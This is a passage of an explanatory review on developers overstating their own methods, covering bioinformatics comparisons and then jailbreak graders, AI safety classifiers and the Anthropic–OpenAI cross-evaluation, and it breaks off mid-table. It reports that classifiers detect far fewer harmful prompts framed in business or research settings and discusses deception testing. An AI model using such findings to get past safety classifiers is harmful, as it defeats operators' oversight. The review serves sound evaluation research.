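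The best evidence on what happens when developers test their own method against rivals comes from data-analysis methods, such as programs that correct laboratory measurements or predict survival from genetic data. Anyone with the code and data can rerun a test of these methods, without the years of follow-up needed to test predictions of reoffending.

### The self-assessment trap

People who publish a new method usually have to test it themselves. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) pointed out that referees and journals in computational biology require researchers to compare their algorithm with existing ones, which forces them to be "judge, jury and executioner". The researchers' own method then comes out best implausibly often.

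Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks about programs that match short fragments of DNA to a reference genome. In every speaker's table, the speaker's own program came first and a program called Bowtie came second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best. This makes sense because the speakers had no stake in how their rivals' programs ranked against each other, and they all placed Bowtie highest among them.

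### Following the same two methods into later papers

If a field is making progress, new methods should usually beat old ones, so a high success rate in the papers that introduce them is not suspicious in itself. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) used a paired design to separate progress from optimism in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*. Suppose a paper introduces method B and reports that it beats an older method, A. Other researchers later introduce method C and compare it with both. They want C to win, but they have no stake in whether B beats A, so their paper contains a neutral comparison of A and B.

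Both papers compare the same two methods, so any real advantage of B should appear in both. Progress can explain why B wins, but not why it wins less often when its developers aren't running the test.

Buchka and colleagues applied this design to methods for preparing data from a microarray that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in the genome. They found 27 relevant studies and counted how often the newer method in each pair won, counting a tie as half a win.

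| What they counted | Papers introducing the newer method | Later neutral papers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result of each paper (19 pairs) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Each substudy within a paper (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win 50% of the time. Their win rate was about 45 percentage points above that in the papers that introduced them and about 14 points above it in neutral papers, so roughly a third of the apparent lead remained. The fraction is the same in the substudies, which also show that authors report tests in which their method loses, even when it wins overall. The separate results in a paper are therefore worth reading.

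These percentages are less certain than they look. The person extracting the results knew which papers introduced a method and expected them to be optimistic, and some of the graphs were hard to read. The comparisons also overlap, because one paper can compare its new method with several older ones, so Buchka and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals. If the 19 comparisons were independent and the newer method had a 64.3% chance of winning each one, it would win 18 or more only about 0.3% of the time. The overlap makes such a result more likely, by an unknown amount.

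Buchka and colleagues recorded which method won but not by how much, and a small change in scores can reverse many close results. If the newer method's lead were normally distributed across comparisons, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the drop in its win rate from 94.7% to 64.3% would mean that the introducing papers overstated its average lead by about 2.5 points.

Some of the drop could also come from carelessness in the later papers. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018) warn in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* that researchers introducing a method spend most of their energy on it and may not get the best out of the others. If A and B were both run carelessly in the paper introducing C, chance would play a larger part in which won, and B's win rate would move towards 50% even if B were clearly better. On the other hand, researchers may be more likely to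 retest methods that have already proved useful, which would make the neutral win rate too high for new methods in general.

### Choices that favour the author's method

Authors can search for datasets on which their method does well, leave out the strongest rivals, or emphasize the measure that gives the best result. They can do this after seeing the results or by guessing beforehand what will help. Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, gives the example of simulated data that follow the new method's assumptions. This gives the method an advantage even if the authors change nothing after seeing the results. If a method or simulation involves random numbers, authors can also rerun it until they get a lucky result.

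Unequal effort can also favor the developers' own method. Boulesteix and Eugster describe how authors tend to accept a poor result for a rival method but look hard for a programming error when their own does badly. Authors may also search for the best settings for their own method and leave the others on their defaults. Suppose two methods each score 80 with default settings and 84 after tuning. A team that tunes only its own method will report a lead of 4 points, which would disappear if the team tuned both or neither.

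Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much such choices can change a ranking. They took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival and ranked the methods again under every combination of these options:

- nine selections from the 18 datasets, including all of them and only those with many or few patients
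- two measures of accuracy
- four ways of filling in results when a method failed to run
- four ways of combining the results across datasets

This gave 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others reached second place. Even the remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, came third in some rankings. Ten of the methods came last or nearly last at least once.

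A researcher could get a good result without trying all 288 combinations. Nießl and colleagues started from the original study's choices and changed one at a time, keeping whichever option most improved a given method's rank. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. Most needed no more than two changes. The choice of datasets and accuracy measure mattered most, while the treatment of failed runs usually made little difference.

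All of these options were defensible, so a reader could not have identified a favourable choice from the final paper alone. The experiment shows how much freedom researchers have, but not how often they take advantage of it.

### The best of several versions

Developers usually try several versions of a method before publishing one. Suppose a team tries ten equally good versions whose test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the team reports only the highest score, it will overstate the method's true performance by 4.6 points on average.

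This follows from the expected value of the largest of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

∫ *x* × 10 × φ(*x*) × Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54

Here φ(*x*) is the normal density at *x*, and Φ(*x*)⁹ is the probability that the other nine versions all score below *x*. The factor of 10 is there because any of the ten could be the highest. Multiplying 1.54 by the standard deviation of 3 gives 4.6.

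A team that tries more versions of its own method is more likely to beat an equally good rival tested in only one version. If the team tries ten versions and all ten are as good as the rival, each of the eleven has the same chance of the highest score, so the team wins 10 times out of 11.

| Versions tried | Average overstatement (points) | Chance of beating an equally good rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
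| 2 | 1.7 | 67% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 83% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 91% |
| 20 | 5.6 | 95% |

A team that tried 20 versions would win about as often as the authors did in the papers that Buchka and colleagues studied. Those authors didn't necessarily try 20 versions, because many of the new methods really were better and other choices could also have helped.

The overstatement is smaller if the versions tend to do well or badly on the same datasets, as versions of one method probably do. If their scores correlate at 0.8, the overstatement from ten versions falls to 2.1 points. Using four times as many datasets would halve it again. The team's chance of winning is also lower than in the table if its versions resemble each other more than they resemble the rival.

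Choosing the highest-scoring version is still sensible, because the versions may really differ in quality, but reporting the score that led the team to choose it overstates its performance. Testing the chosen version again on new datasets would remove the overstatement, provided the team reported the new score whatever it was.

Readers rarely know how many versions a team tried. Sauer points out that informal testing is a natural part of developing a method and hard to document in full. If the team reuses the datasets from that testing in the published comparison, it has already adapted its method to them, possibly without noticing.

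### Testing each method on a rival's terms

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, looked for the causes of these drops in performance with an experiment they call cross-design validation. They took two papers that each introduced a method for the same task and reran both papers' tests. They then tested each method using the other paper's study design (its datasets, rival methods and criteria). Swapping study designs could also work for other tools with public test data, including automated graders of AI responses.

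They did this for two tasks: sorting cancer patients into subtypes (PINSPlus and NEMO) and looking for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another (SFMEB and MBCdeg).

| Method | With its own paper's design | With the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly best | Fourth at best, and near the bottom on some criteria |
| NEMO | Ahead, but less clearly | Still best |
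| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good, with occasional failures | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse on the rival's design. To find out why, Nießl and colleagues also swapped the datasets, the rival methods and the criteria separately. The datasets made the most difference for both tasks. PINSPlus came first in predicting survival in every combination that used its own paper's datasets, but was among the worst in those that used NEMO's.

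This is surprising because both teams used data from the same public archive. All ten cancer types in the NEMO paper were also among the 34 in the PINSPlus paper. In nine of those ten, PINSPlus had found subtypes with significantly different survival when run on its own team's version of the data. Nießl and colleagues therefore attributed the difference for these cancers mainly to how the teams had prepared the data. For one type of measurement, for instance, the NEMO team kept only the 5,000 variables that varied most between patients, while the PINSPlus team kept more than 20,000 in all ten cancers and more than 360,000 in half of them.

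Nießl and colleagues did not assume that anyone had picked a favourable design. They thought this especially unlikely for NEMO, because its developers had reused the design of an earlier comparison study. NEMO was also the only method that held up, as one would expect if reusing a design protects against optimism, but one case is weak evidence.

One error in the SFMEB paper worked against its own method. A default software setting replaced some of the AUCs with 1 minus the correct value, which made some rival methods look better than they were. SFMEB's lead grew after Nießl and colleagues corrected the error.

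They name two other possible reasons for the drops:

- **Expertise.** A method's developers know how to adapt its settings to new data, while other researchers may have to guess. This is similar to the fidelity argument for risk-assessment instruments. Nießl and colleagues chose the settings before seeing any results, but acknowledged that the developers might have chosen better ones.
- **Field of application.** A rival's design may test a method on tasks it was not made for, or leave out the ones it handles best. SFMEB does not require the user to put samples on a common scale first, a step that often goes wrong with difficult data. The tests in the MBCdeg paper did not include such data, so this strength made no difference there.

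The experiment covered four methods, with only one new design for each, so it cannot show how common such drops are or how much each cause contributes. The four papers may also not be typical, because Nießl and colleagues could only use papers with public code that ran without errors, and most of the papers they looked at did not qualify.

Sauer explains why it is hard to prove that a particular comparison was biased. Several neutral teams would have to repeat it, asking the same question and knowing each method as well as the original authors did. Papers seldom state the question precisely enough for this, and people who know a method well often like it, so they may not be neutral.

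Some developers admit the pressure to report good results. Sauer quotes a preprint in which the developers of MBCdeg wrote that they had claimed high performance for their method, as other authors do, because a new method usually needs some merit to get published. They removed the statement from the final version.

### Who counts as neutral

Boulesteix and Eugster define a neutral comparison by three criteria. First, the comparison itself must be the main purpose of the paper, which rules out papers introducing a new method. Second, the authors must be reasonably neutral. Someone who published one of the methods six months ago is less likely to be neutral than a consultant who has often used several of them. Third, the authors must choose the methods, datasets and measures rationally. For example, they could include every method used in at least three practical studies and draw the datasets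 at random from a collection that represents the field.

A neutral author may still use a method badly, and developers whose method does poorly will often raise this objection. Nießl and colleagues (2021) address it by counting authors as neutral only if they have equal experience with all the methods. Sauer treats experience separately, because a comparison by people with unequal experience can be useful to readers whose experience is similarly unequal.

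The same methods may rank differently when experts test them than when newcomers do, just as a risk-assessment instrument can stop outperforming its rivals when ordinary staff use it. A neutral comparison should therefore state how well its authors knew each method.

Authors can also ask developers for help without letting them control the test, either by having them check the settings or by inviting the developers of every method to join the study and run their own methods. Organized challenges go further. In the DREAM challenges in computational biology, the organizers fix the data and the scoring, and developers submit entries. All of these arrangements measure what experts can achieve, which may be more than an ordinary user will get.

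Researchers with no stake in any of the methods can still be biased. They may hope for a clear winner because it makes a more exciting paper, or expect a familiar kind of method to do well. Sauer therefore considers neutrality a matter of degree and recommends that authors disclose their preferences.

### Planning the comparison in advance

*On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction common in medicine to research on data-analysis methods. Exploratory research looks for promising ideas, while confirmatory research tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. Lange and colleagues argue that a paper introducing a method is nearly always exploratory, because the developers have no earlier evidence from which to plan a rigorous test, are not neutral, and may have developed the method on the same data they use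 to test it. If so, readers should treat the claim that the new method is better as a hypothesis for someone else to test.

Tests that compare only existing methods seem to be rare. Lange and colleagues examined 115 articles from 2023 in two biostatistics journals, and in 106 (92%) the authors evaluated a method they proposed in the same article. Only nine articles dealt exclusively with existing methods. Explicit hypotheses appeared in only one of the 115, and they concerned methods that its authors had partly proposed. Both journals emphasize new methods, so authors may evaluate their own methods less often elsewhere.

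Lange and colleagues recommend that researchers write a detailed plan before a confirmatory comparison and preferably register it publicly. The plan should specify the methods, datasets, settings and measures, and what the researchers will do if a method fails to run. It should also include a statement about the researchers' neutrality. Registration makes later changes visible, but it doesn't stop researchers from planning a test that favors their own method.

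Blinding can also help. One team member can replace the methods' names with letters before the others analyse the results, so that they cannot steer the analysis towards a favourite. Sauer describes a simulation study in which the people who chose the methods' settings did not know how their colleagues had generated the data.

The plan should also justify the number of datasets. If one method leads another by 2 points on average, but the lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers need about 50 datasets to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead. Most comparisons use far fewer. Lange and colleagues cite a survey of 103 papers from major machine-learning conferences, in which more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

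Even careful planning leaves some decisions open. The survival comparison that Nießl and colleagues reanalysed in 288 ways was meant to be neutral, and the researchers had fixed much of the design in advance. They still had to make some choices during the study, and Lange and colleagues, two of whom had worked on it, don't count it as strictly confirmatory. When researchers change a plan after seeing results, Sauer recommends that they also report the earlier versions, so that readers can check whether the same method performs best each time.

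## Comparing automated graders and safety classifiers for AI

Researchers can also run cross-design tests on automated graders, which label a model's responses as harmful or acceptable after a safety test. Safety classifiers instead screen prompts and responses while people use the model, so that the operator can block harmful ones.

The evidence on graders comes mainly from one comparison of six tools by a researcher who developed none of them. The evidence on classifiers comes from three comparisons of 10 to 19 tools each, and only five tools appear in all three. No formal meta-analysis of developers' and outsiders' results appears to exist for either kind of tool.

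### How a grader reaches a verdict

Most of these graders assess jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The grader receives the original harmful request and the model's response, and classifies the response as compliant or not. Researchers then report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the grader counted as successful.

Early graders searched each response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any response without one as compliance. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of how this fails. Someone asked a model for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and the model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The warning contained no refusal phrase, so the grader counted it as a successful jailbreak.

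Many newer graders use a language model to judge whether the response complies with the request. This catches refusals in unusual wording, but the model may classify a response as compliant when it sounds cooperative but contains nothing the person asked for. Some developers therefore split the judgment into several steps.

Graders also differ in what they count as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) notes that JailbreakRadar counts incomplete or fictionalized help as a success, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. If a model supplies half of what the person asked for, the two graders can disagree even though both work as intended.

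### How false positives inflate failure rates

Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests. A grader that catches 90% of the compliant responses, with false positives on 10% of the others, will report a rate of

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14%,

which is nearly three times the true one. If a second model complies with 10% of requests, the grader will report 18%. The second model is twice as likely to comply, but it looks only about 1.3 times as likely. The relative inflation is worst for the safest models, because nearly all their responses are acceptable and therefore open to false positives.

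Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. For the first model, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The correction only works if the error rates were measured on responses similar to the ones being graded.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), which measures how well models withstand jailbreaks, reports grader error rates that are inconsistent with its results. When the benchmark's developers checked their grader against human labels, it missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of acceptable ones. At that false positive rate, even a model that never broke the rules would have a reported violation rate of 37.9%. Yet the eight tested models averaged only 18.65% with jailbreaks and 11.08%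 without them.

Applying the correction to the 18.65% gives −42%, which is impossible, so the grader must have had a lower false positive rate on the benchmark's own responses than on the labelled ones. The labelled set may have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade. Whatever the reason, readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

Maple and colleagues compare each model with a reference model, which they expect to cancel some of the grader's error, but they warn that the error may vary between models. For example, two models might each comply with 5% of requests, with the grader detecting 90% of those cases. If the false positive rate were 10% for one model and 20% for the other, which tends to answer in the form of a story, their reported rates would be 14% and 23.5%.

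The grader's own developers reported these unflattering error rates, so a stake in a tool doesn't always lead to a favourable report. But they also used the same labelled set to help choose this grader from several candidates, so the error rates may be higher on new responses.

### Human labels as the reference standard

A grader's accuracy usually means how often it agrees with human labels, so a comparison can only be as good as those labels. Mu used two labelled datasets, each released by the developers of a grader.

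- **JailbreakQR** comes from the developers of JADES. It contains 400 responses from four models. Three people labelled each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and the majority decided. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.823, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.
- **JailMeter-Eva** comes from the developers of JailMeter. It contains 330 responses from one model, GPT-4o mini, labelled as failed or successful. Mu lists no number of annotators and no measure of their agreement.

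Nine reviewers independently labelled the same 40 responses for the MLCommons benchmark. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 for whether the response treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave real help. A single reviewer then labelled the remaining 819 responses, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

If 4% of a dataset's labels are wrong, a perfect grader will have a measured accuracy of 96%, and a grader that shares the annotators' mistakes could score higher. This favors developers who label a dataset by the same idea of success they built into their grader.

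Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this openly in *JailMeter*. They labelled a response as successful if it showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely, clearly and on topic, and JailMeter applies nearly the same rule. They also removed responses containing common refusal phrases, because most graders classify those easily. A grader that only searched for these phrases would therefore count all 330 remaining responses as successful. Only 73 were successful, so its accuracy would be 22%. The same grader could do well on a dataset full of refusals.

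### Six graders on two developers' datasets

Mu ran all six graders on both datasets. Five of them need a general-purpose language model as a judge, and Mu gave all five the same one. The sixth, HarmBench, uses its own classifier. JailbreakQR's partially successful responses counted as successes.

| Grader | How it reaches a verdict | Accuracy on JailbreakQR | Accuracy on JailMeter-Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
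| JADES | Splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| StrongREJECT | Checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the response is | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| HarmBench | Applies a classifier trained to recognize the harmful behaviour | 88.3% | At most 93.0% |
| JailMeter | Extracts the relevant parts of the response, then judges only those | At most 89.5% | At most 93.0% |
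| JailbreakBench | Asks for one overall verdict | Below 88.3% | 85.5% |
| JailbreakRadar | Requires new content, some help or willingness to help, and relevance | Below 88.3% | At most 93.0% |

The upper limits follow from Mu's ranking, in which JADES came first and StrongREJECT second on both datasets.

JADES passed this partial cross-design test, beating JailMeter on data from JailMeter's own developers. It also led StrongREJECT by about the same margin on both datasets, making 11 fewer errors in 400 responses on its own developers' data and 7 fewer in 330 on JailMeter's. In the experiment by Nießl and colleagues, three of four methods did worse on a rival's design.

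JADES's lead over StrongREJECT is small enough that chance could play a part. Across both datasets, JADES made about 47 errors and StrongREJECT about 65. A paired test excludes the responses that both graders got wrong and checks whether the remaining errors are split too unevenly to be due to chance. The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the graders shared at least 14 errors. They probably did, because they used the same judge model, but the evidence that JADES is better is still modest.

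Mu's test did not reproduce JailMeter's reported accuracy. Huang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 97.27% on JailMeter-Eva, or nine errors in 330 responses, substantially better than eight existing graders. In Mu's test on the same responses, JailMeter made at least 23 errors, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Both tests used the same labels, so a different definition of success cannot explain the increase either.

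The judge model is a more likely cause. JailMeter calls it several times in sequence to divide up the response, extract and check evidence, and give a verdict, so a mistake in an early step can carry over into later ones. JailMeter's developers may also have written their instructions for a particular model. However, JADES also works in several steps, and it did well with Mu's judge model. If JailMeter needs a particular model to reach 97%, it will probably score lower with others.

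StrongREJECT's second place is informative because neither dataset came from its developers. JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar did poorly even on JailbreakQR, whose questions came from their own benchmarks, and JailbreakRadar shares four authors with JADES. Familiar questions and shared authors were therefore not enough for a good result.

#### What accuracy hides

On JailMeter-Eva, 257 of the 330 jailbreaks failed, so a grader that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, only about 8 points better. Mu also reports its precision (the share of flagged responses that were truly successful) as 64.7% and its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) as 69.6%. These figures imply 30 false positives and 18 missed successes.

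With those errors, JailbreakBench would report 85 successes instead of the actual 73, an attack success rate of 26% instead of 22%. The inflation looks mild because the missed successes offset more than half of the false positives. On a dataset with fewer true successes, fewer misses would offset the false positives. JADES had 10 false positives and 6 misses, which gives a reported rate of 23%.

#### How far the comparison can be trusted

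The two datasets contain only English responses from older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4. Newer models may refuse or comply in ways that are harder to grade. Each dataset also comes from developers of a grader being tested, so Mu puts more weight on results that hold across both. A third dataset from people with no grader of their own would be a better test.

Using one judge model for every grader prevents a grader from winning just because its developers paid for a better model. It also makes the comparison less realistic, since the model may not suit every grader's instructions equally well, and another judge model could change the ranking. Mu chose a version of Qwen with its refusals removed so that it would process harmful text. Mu also tested StrongREJECT's written rubric, not the fine-tuned scoring model its developers released, so the results do not measure how well that model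 works.

Even StrongREJECT's cutoff varies between studies. StrongREJECT produces a score from 0 to 1, and researchers must decide how high a score counts as a successful jailbreak. Mu used what the paper calls the released threshold. Davis and colleagues used 0.5 because, they write, the original rubric does not define a threshold. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), which also compares a new grader with StrongREJECT and JADES, uses 0.25. Results for "StrongREJECT" from these three papers may therefore describe different tools.

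Yujie Mu co-wrote none of the six graders' papers and gives no institutional affiliation. The paper has no competing-interests statement. Ten of its 70 references were co-written by J. Chu, the first author of both JADES and JailbreakRadar, and several of those concern other subjects, such as privacy leaks. This does not establish a connection, since Mu may know that group's work well, and JailbreakRadar's poor result does not suggest favouritism. But JADES, the group's newer grader, ranked first, so a statement about any ties would have been useful.

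### A new grader in its developers' own test

Davis and colleagues' grader uses a language model to infer the original request from the response alone. It then generates five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something slightly different. For each decoy, the grader records whether the inferred request or the decoy is closer to the original, or that neither matches. The jailbreak counts as successful if the inferred request is closer in most of these comparisons.

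They tested it on human-labelled responses from StrongREJECT and HarmBench, using three small language models as judges. The table shows the average distance between each grader's score and the human score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Grader | StrongREJECT data | HarmBench data |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic reconstruction (the new grader) | 0.147 | 0.224 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.338 | 0.405 |
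| Search for refusal phrases | 0.556 | 0.297 |

Asking a language model a simple yes-or-no question scored between 0.165 and 0.191 on the StrongREJECT data, depending on the judge, and 0.389 on average on the HarmBench data. The new grader came first on both datasets. Its developers had created neither, so this is better evidence than a win on their own data.

StrongREJECT's rubric did surprisingly poorly on its developers' data. Only 21% of the responses were successful jailbreaks, so a grader that gave every response a zero would have an average error of roughly 0.2, and the rubric's error was higher. Its F1 score was between 29% and 35%, compared with 89.8% and 85.0% on the two datasets in Mu's test.

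The choice of judge probably explains much of this. Davis and colleagues used models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and Mu used one with 27 billion. StrongREJECT should give refusals a score of zero, but in a separate test the average was about 0.4 with two of the three small judges and about 0.1 with the third. The smaller judges seem to have applied the rubric poorly, and the 0.5 threshold may also have affected the F1 scores. Davis and colleagues were looking for a grader that works with small models, so their comparison was not necessarily unfair to StrongREJECT. But their result is a poor guide to how StrongREJECT performs with a larger judge.

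They also left out fine-tuned classifiers, because developers had trained these on some of the responses in the test. This was sensible, but it excluded HarmBench's classifier, which was 88.3% accurate on JailbreakQR in Mu's test. JADES and JailMeter were absent too. The new grader therefore ranks first among four methods that don't include the strongest grader in Mu's comparison.

The grader's main weakness is that it misses successful jailbreaks. In a test on responses that fulfilled the request, the language models recovered that request only about 60% of the time. On the HarmBench data, the grader's F1 score ranged from 54% to 79% depending on the judge, while the search for refusal phrases reached 74%. Davis and colleagues accepted these misses to avoid false positives, and they warn against using the grader alone to certify a model as safe. A company deciding whether to release a model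 may care more about missed harmful responses than about false positives.

The new grader reduces the effect of switching judges. One attack's reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88% across the three judges with the yes-or-no question, compared with 36% to 48% with semantic reconstruction. Some of this variation came from the attack itself, because each judge also guided a separate run of it.

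### Classifiers tested on public and new prompts

A safety classifier may also do well on a test because it was trained on the same prompts. Developers need many harmful prompts for training, and the easiest to obtain are the public ones that other researchers use for testing.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young concluded that all the models performed substantially worse on new attacks.

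However, the two sets of prompts are not directly comparable, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. Most classifiers rarely flag harmless prompts, so they would score higher on the public set even if they detected the same share of harmful prompts in both. Detection rates for harmful prompts alone can be calculated from Young's totals. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

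| Classifier | Reported drop in accuracy | Harmful public prompts detected | Harmful new prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9.9 points | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

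The first three classifiers detected far fewer of the new prompts. But Llama Guard 3 8B detected about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so its 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

Overlap with training data could explain the large drops, but Young acknowledges that he cannot prove it. The new prompts also differ in style. The public ones often state a harmful aim directly, while the new ones put it in a business or research setting. Young wrote the new prompts himself and may have favoured styles he expected to work. Some labels are also debatable. One new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many people would consider harmless.

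A better test for overlap would use new prompts in the same direct style as the public ones. If detection still fell sharply, the classifiers had probably learned the public prompts themselves. If it did not, the change of style more likely caused the earlier drop.

### The same classifiers in three comparisons

Two other teams tested many of the same tools. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built a test from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity, and ran 19 classifiers on it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 classifiers on prompts, final responses and the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The table shows the five classifiers that appear in all three comparisons.

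| Classifier | Accuracy in Young's test | F1 in POLY-GUARD, lowest to highest | F1 on prompts in TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 82.8% | 55–87% | 86.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 0–27% | 49.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 46–52% | 48.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 2–51% | 60.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 14–82% | 73.1% |

WildGuard ranks first in both Young's test and TRACE, but the order of the other four classifiers is almost reversed. Young found that the smaller versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma beat the larger ones and suggested that small models may generalize better. In TRACE, the larger versions won. Developer advantage cannot explain these reversals, because Meta made both versions of Llama Guard and Google made both versions of ShieldGemma.

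Part of the explanation is that Young measured accuracy on a set of prompts that was about 65% harmful, which favored classifiers that flagged a lot. Llama Guard 3 1B detected 57.6% of the harmful prompts but let through only 64.1% of the harmless ones, which gives a diagnostic odds ratio of 2.4. The 8B version detected 21.8% of the harmful prompts and let through 97.3% of the harmless ones, for an odds ratio of 10. By odds ratio, the larger version is clearly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, although it misses most of the harmful ones at its standard cutoff.

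F1 scores can also mislead. POLY-GUARD pairs unsafe examples with safe ones, so flagging half the examples at random would give an F1 of about 50%, close to Llama Guard 3 1B's result in every field. In TRACE, 57% of prompts were unsafe, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 73%, the same as Llama Guard 3 8B's, even though a chatbot that blocked every prompt would be unusable.

#### Different definitions of harm

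POLY-GUARD shows how much a classifier's score depends on the rules it enforces. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5% on cybersecurity prompts and 5.3% on prompts based on the EU's AI Act. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored about 20% on some social media prompts and zero on finance. A classifier designed to find violence or hate speech may not cover insider trading. If so, the buyer needs a different tool, but the low score doesn't show that the developer exaggerated.

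The best tool also varied by field, which a single average would hide. IBM's Granite Guardian models did best in finance and human resources, while a classifier based on GPT-4o did best on social media. Kang and colleagues may also have a stake in the results, since two of them are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company that could benefit if existing classifiers look inadequate.

Classifiers' scores and rankings also depend on the type of text they classify. In TRACE, WildGuard's F1 fell from 86.4% on prompts to 69.9% on final responses and 59.6% on reasoning. PolyGuard-8B, a classifier unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark, came first on prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard-8B came first on responses and reasoning.

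The labels in TRACE come mostly from a majority vote of three language models. People reviewed a case only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict. One of the three models is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are among the tested classifiers. If Alibaba's models tend to classify content similarly, Qwen3Guard's scores will be slightly too high, even though Alibaba did not run the test. Wu and colleagues could check this by having people label a random sample.

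#### Whether developers have an advantage

Measuring developer advantage directly would require developers and outsiders to test the same classifier on the same prompts, which none of these comparisons does. In a typical developer's result, cited by Young, WildGuard's developers found that adding their classifier to a chatbot cut the rate of successful jailbreaks from 80% to 2.4%, a 97% reduction. In Young's test, WildGuard detected 78% of all the harmful prompts and about 40% of the new ones. The gap cannot be attributed to affiliation, because the developers counted harmful outcomes, Young counted flagged prompts, and they used different data.

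Outside evaluators can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Young used a set of rules to turn each classifier's output into a verdict and counted unclear output as an error. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B correctly flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. For the remaining 38% or so, it gave no clear verdict, and sometimes answered the prompt instead. An operator who blocked every prompt without a clear verdict would stop 87.5% of the harmful ones, but would also block about a third of the harmless ones. Granite Guardian's developers might have avoided the unclear output by using settings they knew to work. The creators of risk-assessment instruments make the same argument about fidelity.

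## Which results of AI safety evaluation suites are reported, and by whom

Anyone who builds a safety evaluation suite has a reason to want others to use it. A suite attracts attention if it shows clear differences between models or reveals alarming behaviour, so its builder may prefer tests that models fail. An AI company that builds a suite may also sell a model that the suite ranks, and would want that model to do well. The creator of a violence-risk instrument has no comparable reason to care which patient scores lowest.

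### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies published results for the same six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can run with or without this step.

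*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which a Claude-based agent invented situations and played the user in long conversations, and Claude Opus 4 scored them. For its half, OpenAI (2025) mostly used fixed sets of prompts, plus 13 staged tasks it had designed with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The table shows the main results.

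| Built by | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious |
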